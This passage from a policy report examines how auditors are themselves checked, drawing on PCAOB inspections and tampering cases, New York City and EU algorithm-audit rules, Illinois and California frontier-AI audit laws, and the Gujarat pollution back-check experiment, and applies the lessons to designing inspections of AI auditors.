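The falling deficiency rates are more direct evidence, but they have a similar problem, since firms learn what inspectors look for and may improve only there. PCAOB inspectors also examine areas they have rarely reviewed in the past, which provides a partial check. They found deficiencies in 15% of those areas in 2023 and 10% in 2024, which suggests that the improvement that year was not limited to the areas firms expected inspectors to review. PCAOB staff attribute the improvement to closer supervision, more training and more time working together in person.

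Inspections can also lead auditors to shift effort between audits without doing more work overall. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied the large firms' internal inspections, which staff can often predict. Audit teams concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm later selected, which made a good rating more likely. There was some evidence that this extra work also improved the companies' financial reporting in the inspection year. But a rating earned that way is weak evidence of the quality of the audits that the team expected nobody to check.

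### Reworked and backdated files

Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG's US firm obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. They then had colleagues review and revise the audit files before the inspectors arrived. In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating by staff on training exams.

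Even a random sample is misleading if the firm learns in advance which audits inspectors will review. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 audits are deficient and inspectors choose 10 at random. They should find about three deficient audits. If staff know which 10 were chosen, they need to repair only those three files to get a perfect result, and about 27 audits remain deficient.

Auditors can also falsify the files that inspectors read. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for issuing false audit reports and then trying to hide this by altering working papers and misleading investigators. In 2021 it fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 because staff had changed the clocks on their computers to backdate their sign-offs. A sign-off is supposed to show that someone reviewed the work before the firm issued its opinion, so a false date can hide the fact that no one did.

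Someone who reads only the finished file may not notice any of this. In the KPMG case, a partner who learned that her own audit was on a leaked list reported it inside the firm, which then told the regulators. An inspector who suspects tampering needs witnesses like her, or records the audit team doesn't control, such as a server's log of when each document changed.

The PCAOB has also shortened the time available for tampering by cutting auditors' deadline for assembling the final file from 45 days after releasing a report to 14, first for the largest firms and then for the rest. The shorter deadline would have hindered KPMG, whose staff began their main round of revisions in late March 2016, after the firm had issued its reports on those audits but within the 45 days.

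### Doubts about the PCAOB itself

The reliability of the PCAOB's results depends on its own independence, which is now in dispute. The Trump administration's SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, but Canadian Accountant reports that it then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff.

George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts the latest Big Four results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, instead of 8%. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. His calculation can't show whether the audits improved, the inspectors picked easier audits to review,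 or the inspectors became more lenient.

Kramer suspects leniency, partly because the reports have different dates. A year earlier, all the Big Four reports had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. He thinks the most likely reason is that firms persuaded the PCAOB's board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. The board's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, whose rate fell the most, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether they recused themselves. The PCAOB also did not publish a study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before.

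He admits that this is speculation, and there is evidence against it. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In 2025, months before the present chair took office, the PCAOB's acting chair announced that preliminary results were improving. Rates have also been low before. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, when inspectors faulted only two of the 53 Deloitte audits they examined.

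The draft reports could settle much of this. If they contained many more findings than the final reports, they would strongly support Kramer's suspicion. The public can't see the drafts, but firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer urges those committees to ask for them. Congress could also demand them.

*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that the present chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control. The plan is based on a rule about those systems, and the SEC approved changes to that rule on 2 November, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A good system can prevent faults in thousands of audits that inspectors never read. But a firm can ignore its excellent written procedures, and inspectors find that out by reading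 files. Investors may also lose representation inside the PCAOB, which planned in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

The PCAOB still has considerable powers. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) notes that in September a federal court ruled in the PCAOB's favour in a case brought by two anonymous auditors facing disciplinary proceedings. In November the PCAOB stripped 97 audit firms of their registration, the largest such group in its history, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026).

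### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This non-profit would be able to change its methods as quickly as private companies do, and could punish a poor auditor by withdrawing its accreditation. The government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published analyses of how good audits are.

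Government approval would give authority to the standards, but it would also let the government weaken them. Kramer's suspicions about the SEC concern this kind of influence. The new body would need fixed terms for its leaders and a budget that no single official could cut. It should also publish each year how many draft findings its board removed.

Such a body would already have plenty to read if auditors and developers gave it access. METR's file on Anthropic should contain the evidence, most of it not public, behind its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's file on the Hugging Face attack includes the drafts with OpenAI's comments, and an inspector could compare a sample of the AI-written labels with the transcripts. Apollo's notes from its work at OpenAI could show which of the employees' statements the company refused to confirm.

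There are so few AI audits that inspectors could read every file, which would avoid the bias that comes from selecting riskier audits. But it would be hard to keep developers anonymous. The PCAOB can identify a company only by a letter because there are thousands of public companies. There are only about seven frontier developers, so most specialists would recognise "Developer A" from a description of its model. The inspection body would have to name developers or publish less about each audit.

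The lack of settled criteria is a greater difficulty. Inspectors base a Part I.A finding on detailed standards for the evidence an opinion needs, but there is no accepted standard for how many ways an evaluator must try to draw out a dangerous ability before reporting that it found none. Until there is one, inspectors could hold auditors to their own claims. If an auditor claims the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which calls for interviews across departments, but the file has notes from only one team, that is a deficiency under any standard. Inspectors would have a much weaker basis for saying that an auditor who ran 200 tests should have run 2,000.

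Inspectors with no ties to a developer or an auditor would be as hard to find as panellists with no such ties. The PCAOB has this problem even though financial auditing has many thousands of qualified people. An AI body could pair an AI specialist with an experienced financial inspector, who can tell when the file contains no evidence for a conclusion.

PCAOB inspectors rely on the files an accounting firm keeps from its audits. An AI auditor, however, may have to study a developer's records on the developer's premises and leave with little more than notes. An inspector who visited the auditor's office would then find conclusions without the evidence for them. The audit contract would have to require the developer to preserve everything the auditor saw and let the inspector read it on its premises.

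That arrangement would leave the developer in charge of the evidence, so the auditor would need a way to detect changes. The auditor could compute a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record even slightly, and keep the codes. The codes reveal nothing about the records' contents, so the developer would have little reason to object on grounds of secrecy. An inspector could later recompute the codes and compare them with the auditor's. If they matched, the inspector would know that nobody had changed the records since the audit, but not whether the records were accurate when the developer handed them over.

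Delay also matters more in AI audits than in accounting. The PCAOB begins most of its inspections within seven months of the audit report, and a company's accounts for a past year don't change during that time. An AI developer may have replaced or shut down the model by then. An inspector could still judge from the working papers whether the auditor had done careful work, but would often be too late to run the tests again. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

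## Audits of algorithms required by law in New York City and the EU

New York City and the European Union already require some companies to hire outside auditors to examine their algorithms and to publish the results. Neither has a body like the PCAOB that routinely reads the auditors' working papers. But researchers and public officials have since looked at some of the same companies, so readers don't have to rely on the audits alone.

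### What New York asks of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that employers use to score or sort people for jobs and promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the latest results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

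New York City's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, however, and the definition doesn't bar an auditor from joining the vendor soon after giving its tool a good result.

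The core of the audit is a simple calculation, which the auditor repeats for categories of sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

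The auditor's choices can change the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also exclude data from certain periods, as long as the public is told. Suppose the tool in the example passed 60 of 500 women in the first half of the year and 90 of 500 in the second, while the rate for men stayed at 20%. An audit of the second half alone would report a ratio of 0.9. There could be a good reason for excluding the first half, such as a new version of the tool in July. A reader would know that the first half was missing but couldn't work out the full-year ratio of 0.75.

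National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* cites city guidance that employers need not act on the outcome of a bias audit. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply with the city's law by posting that number and notifying candidates. But the number could help a rejected applicant who sues, so the employer has a reason not to post it. Since December 2025, New York State law has expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even if those effects were unintended.

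### Why a missing audit proves little

In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. DLA Piper explains that the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. If a company gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45%, it needs no audit. Outsiders can't see the weights, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Compliance could be 100%, if only the 18 employers with audits had a tool that the law covers, or below 5%, if all 391 did. Wright and colleagues called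 this problem "null compliance".

It also affects what we can learn from the audits that employers did post, nearly all of which reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, but selective posting could also produce this pattern. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and half get good results. If all 20 employers with good results post them and only two of the others do, 91% of the public audits are good, compared with 50% of all the audits. The public audits would then give a misleading picture even if each report were accurate.

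The city could fix much of this by making every large employer file a short statement each year, including those that believe the law doesn't cover them. Investigators could then check an employer's claim that it used no covered tool. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that there was no way to verify even what employers did disclose.

### The same 32 companies, reviewed twice

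The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", as quoted by DLA Piper.

The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential instances. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

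Nobody has established that all 17 potential violations were real. Several could belong to one company, and the Comptroller's staff, who were looking for weaknesses in the department's work, may have read the rules strictly. But the department would have missed most of the violations even if far fewer than 17 were real. Assuming its one finding was among them, it caught about 6% if all 17 were real and 20% if only five were.

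Both teams had the same public documents, so lack of access doesn't explain the department's trouble. DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. This is mildly encouraging for readers of AI audits, because someone who checks a published report against a checklist can find faults that a casual reader misses, including some in the auditor's independence. The comparison can't show how many biased tools the auditors missed, because neither team retested the tools.

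The choice of companies limits the review further. Timko and Schmidt explain that the department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. The sample therefore excluded any employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing, and these may be the worst offenders.

### A complaint count as a measure of compliance

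The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received very few during the two years, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), and told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls weren't recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions for filing one were unclear.

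A misrouted call is only the last of several ways to lose a complaint. The applicant first has to realise that software was involved and suspect a violation, and then take the trouble to report it. The expected number of complaints is roughly

complaints received = people affected × share who notice × share of those who complain × share of complaints that arrive

Suppose employers use unaudited tools on 1,000 applicants. If 5% of the applicants notice, 10% of those call the hotline, and 25% of those calls get through, the department can expect 1.25 complaints, with a 29% chance of receiving none. With 2,000 applicants, it can expect 2.5 complaints, but chance variation would make the two cases hard to tell apart. Repairing the hotline would raise the expected number from 1.25 to 5 without any change in employers' behaviour. The 5% and 10% are invented, but the number of complaints depends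 on these rates as much as on the number of violations.

Complaint counts are biased as well as imprecise, because the violations affect whether applicants notice them. Applicants learn about a hiring tool mainly from the notice that the employer has to give them. An employer that gives the notice but posts a sloppy audit may attract a complaint, while one that gives no notice and commissions no audit leaves applicants little reason to suspect anything. Ranking employers by complaints could therefore make the worst offenders look the most compliant.

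Test calls help with part of this problem. The Comptroller's staff knew how many complaints they had made, so they could measure how many got lost. The department could use that figure to correct its complaint count for misrouted calls. It would still need to learn how many applicants notice violations, perhaps by surveying a random sample and comparing their answers with an inspection of the employers' tools.

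The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included clearer filing instructions, better tracking and more careful reviews of bias audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department, citing limited resources, declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the violations that the Comptroller suspected. Timko and Schmidt and the law firms all take their numbers from the Comptroller's report. They also sell advice on complying with the law, so they have some interest in making it sound more threatening.

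The department has since become more aggressive under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists that will help the department build cases, and a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. This could well improve enforcement, but it will also make the complaint count harder to interpret, since publicity and a better hotline would both raise it even if more employers were obeying the law.

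### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of these must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with many duties, such as dealing with reports of illegal content and assessing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create.

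The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter terms for auditors than New York does. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

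The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. Suppose an auditor checks 60 duties and the company has a 3% chance of failing each, independently of the others. The overall opinion will be negative 84% of the time, even though the company meets 97% of its duties on average. The separate conclusions are therefore more useful than the overall opinion for comparing platforms.

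The auditor must also explain which duties it couldn't assess. If its opinion is anything other than positive, the company has a month to write a second report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The company must publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the complete version, with the reasons for each removal. This requirement avoids the main weakness of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which didn't guarantee that any official saw what the company removed.

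The Commission also investigates platforms itself, so its findings can be compared with the auditors'. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching three duties. It found that X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, deceived users about whether an account was authentic. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements did not meet the Act's requirements and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

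The dates make these findings hard to compare with an audit. X's first audit under the Act was due in late August 2024, but the Commission had already published preliminary findings on all three duties that July. An auditor that reached a negative conclusion a few weeks later might have found the problem itself or simply followed the Commission. A positive conclusion would be more surprising, but it wouldn't prove that the auditor had done poor work.

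The auditor and the Commission may disagree because they looked at different periods. A company's advertising archive can get better or worse between the end of an audit and a decision more than a year later. They may also apply different criteria. An auditor could give a good mark for researchers' access because the company has an application form and answers on time, while the Commission checks whether qualified researchers actually get the data. Whether a checkmark deceives people is even more open to judgement. Their powers also differ. The auditor has a right to information but can't punish a company that withholds it, whereas the Commission can inspect premises and impose fines for false or incomplete answers.

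Cases in which the auditor had to give its opinion before the Commission did are more useful. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data, almost a year after both companies had published their first audit reports. An auditor that had given a negative opinion on that duty in 2024 would deserve some credit, but not much, because the Commission had already announced investigations into both companies, so auditors knew where to look, and its preliminary findings may change. The Commission has the complete audit reports, so it could publish a yearly list of the duties on which it and the auditors disagreed, and why.

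### What Illinois will put on record

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Its SB 315 applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028. The frontier AI laws of California and New York have no such requirement (Cooley, 2026).

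The revenue threshold avoids much of the "null compliance" problem because outsiders can usually tell whether a leading AI company earned $500 million, but not how much weight an employer gives to a score. If such a company publishes no audit, readers will have good reason to suspect a violation. This inference could be slightly less reliable because, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, the state can designate equivalent federal requirements, including for audits, and let developers comply with those instead.

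According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor will assess whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. A developer that promises little can therefore pass more easily. For example, if a company dropped its promise to pause development, as several had by July 2026, an auditor could still truthfully report a year later that the company had kept every promise in its framework.

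Accounts of the law disagree on whether the public will see a redacted report or only a summary, which would tell readers much less. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, says that the developer must publish both within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. MS Law Group says that the public gets the summary and regulators get the redacted report. Carahsoft's account is probably the better guide to the final law because MS Law Group was writing before the governor signed the bill, when it could still change.

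Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. If the model later causes harm, investigators should be able to find out what the auditor concluded, but they would also need the working papers to judge whether the conclusion was justified.

### California's rules for auditors

California requires auditors to keep those papers, although it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The state's AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which checks internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must keep their reports and the documentation behind the results for at least ten years. "State law" presumably means California law, so an auditor who worked only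 on audits under Illinois law might not have to register or keep anything.

The required report must disclose more than many published ones do. It must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. But the auditor gives this report to the company it has audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a developer could keep the report private even if it describes what the developer withheld.

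The registry will show each auditor's certifications, the laws under which it works and its standard procedure, apart from trade secrets. Lawmakers weakened the requirement to describe the procedure. An earlier version of the bill required enough detail for a third party to assess whether the auditor's work met recognised industry standards. The final version requires only references to the standards the auditor uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Readers will be able to check that an auditor names a standard, but perhaps not whether its methods meet it.

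The rules on independence cover most of the standard threats. An auditor can't review its own work or have an interest, other than a reasonable fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the past 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. The earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but without that ban, an auditor who hopes for an offer can accept one once the report is finished.

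SB 813, a companion law, creates a more selective category called independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop the criteria for this status by 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications, their proposed tests and methods, and how they manage conflicts of interest. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend an organisation, and must consider poor documentation and misleading audit reports as grounds.

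Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary under SB 813, but developers have an incentive to do it. A defendant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can cite an audit that met the state's standards as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Developers may therefore care most about an audit looking careful when they expect to be sued, so outsiders should examine audits most closely in those circumstances.

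| Law | What someone must keep | What becomes public | What officials can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The audit report, for the life of the model plus five years | A summary and, by Carahsoft's account, a redacted report | The summary and redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | The report and the evidence behind it, for at least ten years | The auditor's registration details, including its standard procedure | Information needed to investigate an alleged violation |
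| California SB 813 | Unredacted versions of documents the organisation redacts when reporting to the state, for five years | The state's criteria for designation | A yearly report on the organisation's methods and on changes in its funding and governance |

The yearly reports under SB 813 should help readers judge an organisation's independence. If the organisation starts receiving money that could create a conflict of interest, it must report the change to the agency and the Legislature. It must also describe and justify any redaction in a published version, as far as secrecy allows. The reports cover the organisation as a whole, so they won't show what it found at a particular developer or what that developer refused to provide.

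The working papers preserved under AB 1405 will contain the best evidence, but officials may seldom read them. The law lets the agency investigate and obtain information after it receives a report of misconduct, but doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. If the suspected auditor is a licensed accountant, California's accountancy board investigates instead. Access to the files therefore depends on complaints, much as it does under New York's hiring law.

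The agency's complainants may at least be better informed, since someone who worked on an audit knows far more about it than a job applicant knows about a hiring tool. An auditor also can't forbid its staff to report misconduct or punish them for doing so. But an audit team may have only a few members, so even an anonymous report could be easy to trace. The agency could check whether its system works by submitting test reports, as the Comptroller's staff did with phone calls. Staff won't report a careless audit if none of them regards it as careless, so the agency would need the power to open files at random to find such audits.

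## Pollution audits in Gujarat: repeating the auditor's measurements

An inspector reading an audit file can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but may not notice if the auditor invented the evidence. The most direct way to check is to repeat the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where engineers took new readings at factories that pollution auditors had recently visited. The experiment also changed how some of the auditors were assigned work and paid.

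### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 for factories with a high potential for pollution. An auditor visits each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor, which created the same kind of conflict of interest as when an AI developer pays for its own audit.

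The regulator thought the audit reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, despite strict rules for auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

Prices also suggested that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. They were right, but the regulator could not tell from their opinion which readings were false or by how much.

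### What the experiment changed

The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
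- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

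The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system. Nobody had told the auditors there to expect this, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Readings just below the limit

The pattern was clearest for soot and dust in chimney gases, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% exceeded it. Of the engineers' readings, 19% fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

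The engineers did not find the cluster below the limit that the auditors had reported. They should have found it if it had an innocent cause, whether factories were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or the regulator had set a limit that most of them could narrowly meet.

Auditors in the old system reported readings that averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks across all pollutants. For one common measure of water pollution, a gap that size would be about twice the legal limit. Readers can also use the published estimates to calculate roughly what share of violations the auditors reported, which is how DeAngelo defined audit quality.

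| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | About 35% | About 86% |

The last row assumes that auditors reported no false violations. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For soot and dust, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

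Some of the gap may not be the auditors' fault. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their filters for the day, but the engineers came without warning. However, factories in the new system also knew the date, and the gap there was nearly 70% smaller. The economists also chose many of the old-system factories they back-checked because those factories' auditors worked in both systems, so the 35% may not be typical of all old-system factories.

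Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the new system.

### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, engineers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including factories that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

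*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated, states that factories cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. This claim is simpler and more impressive than the figures in the economists' article support.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. An accurate audit put these factories at the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a factory expected the regulator to act on them.

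### Which part of the package worked

The experiment measured the effect of the whole package, but not the individual effects of random assignment, pooled payment or back-checks, because every factory in the new system got all of them. With only 473 factories, the economists could not have tested each part separately with reliable results.

They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditors but factories choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. An auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. If the fee rises without back-checks, a dishonest auditor can keep the extra money and report whatever the factory wants.

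Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, which began only in the second year. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just as the bonuses started. That fits with bonuses making auditors more honest. However, no factories stayed in the new system without bonuses, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence for back-checks is more tentative. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently back-checked one of their other clients, probably because they realised that nobody was exempt.

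The proposed common AI Assessment Fund would supply only one part of the package, pooled payment. The Gujarat results don't show that pooled payment would work alone, and the economists' reasoning suggests it would do little if developers still chose their auditors.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, choosing one at random changes little, and the developer may have a real security objection to one of them. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complex.

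### Gujarat after the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

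India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits the government, later examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that auditors' figures for chimney emissions did not match those from the regulator's inspections and from continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the differences. Auditors may have gone back to understating pollution, or the measurements may have come from different days. The public could not investigate because Gujarat did not publish the audit reports.

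Other parts of India have copied some of the ideas. In Odisha, the pollution board exempts some factories from routine inspections if they submit a yearly audit. Under the OSPCB (2017) order, the board picks the auditor at random and pays the fee itself.

National rules of August 2025 also require random assignment. But when an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails if the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. In the experiment, the engineers' readings deserved more trust because the engineers repeated the auditors' measurements and had no stake in the result. An official's report deserves the same trust only if the official has also repeated the measurements.

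### Why a second measurement is such strong evidence

A back-check compares an auditor's reading with a second measurement of what comes out of the same chimney or pipe. The engineers who took the second measurement did not have to know whether the auditor was experienced, well regarded or friendly with the factory's owner.

Repeating the measurements also works when the evidence in the file is false. A made-up reading of 140 would look normal to an inspector who had only the paperwork, and villagers or a panel of experts would have no reason to question it. Because the engineers chose readings at random, their results also show how many problems an auditor missed more directly than any other kind of evidence, though still as an estimate.

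Back-checks can still mislead. The second team may make mistakes, and over more than two years it might start colluding with the auditors, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. If a factory dumps waste from a pipe that isn't on the auditor's list, both teams will miss it.

### The chance of catching a dishonest auditor

A small sample is enough to catch an auditor who falsifies many readings. If each reading has a chance p of a back-check, independently of the others, and an auditor falsifies n of them, then

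chance of being caught at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% chance per reading and 20 false readings, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| False readings | 10% back-checked | 20% back-checked, as in Gujarat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that a back-check always exposes a false reading. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an engineer will often get different numbers. If a back-check exposes a false reading only half the time, the chance of catching an auditor who reports 20 false readings drops from 88% to 64%.

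The chance of catching the auditor drops further if the engineers repeat either all the readings from a visit or none of them. If the 20 false readings come from only four visits, and each visit has a 10% chance of a back-check, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Spreading the back-checks over many visits is therefore better than repeating every reading from a few.

The first row of the table matters most for AI, because an audit might depend on one result, such as whether a model can help build a biological weapon. If an auditor falsified only that result, a 10% sample would have a 90% chance of missing it. The organisers should always repeat the results that decide the conclusion and choose others at random. They also have to keep the choice secret, or auditors could repair the selected work in advance, as KPMG's staff did.

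### What a second team could repeat in an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible. That would help a second team repeat an AI audit, but some parts are much easier to repeat than others.

| Part of the audit | What a second team can do | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of a model | Run the same tests on a saved copy, with the same tools and filters | Whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use |
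| Analysis of logs | Search the logs again and label a random sample afresh | Whether the developer supplied all the logs |
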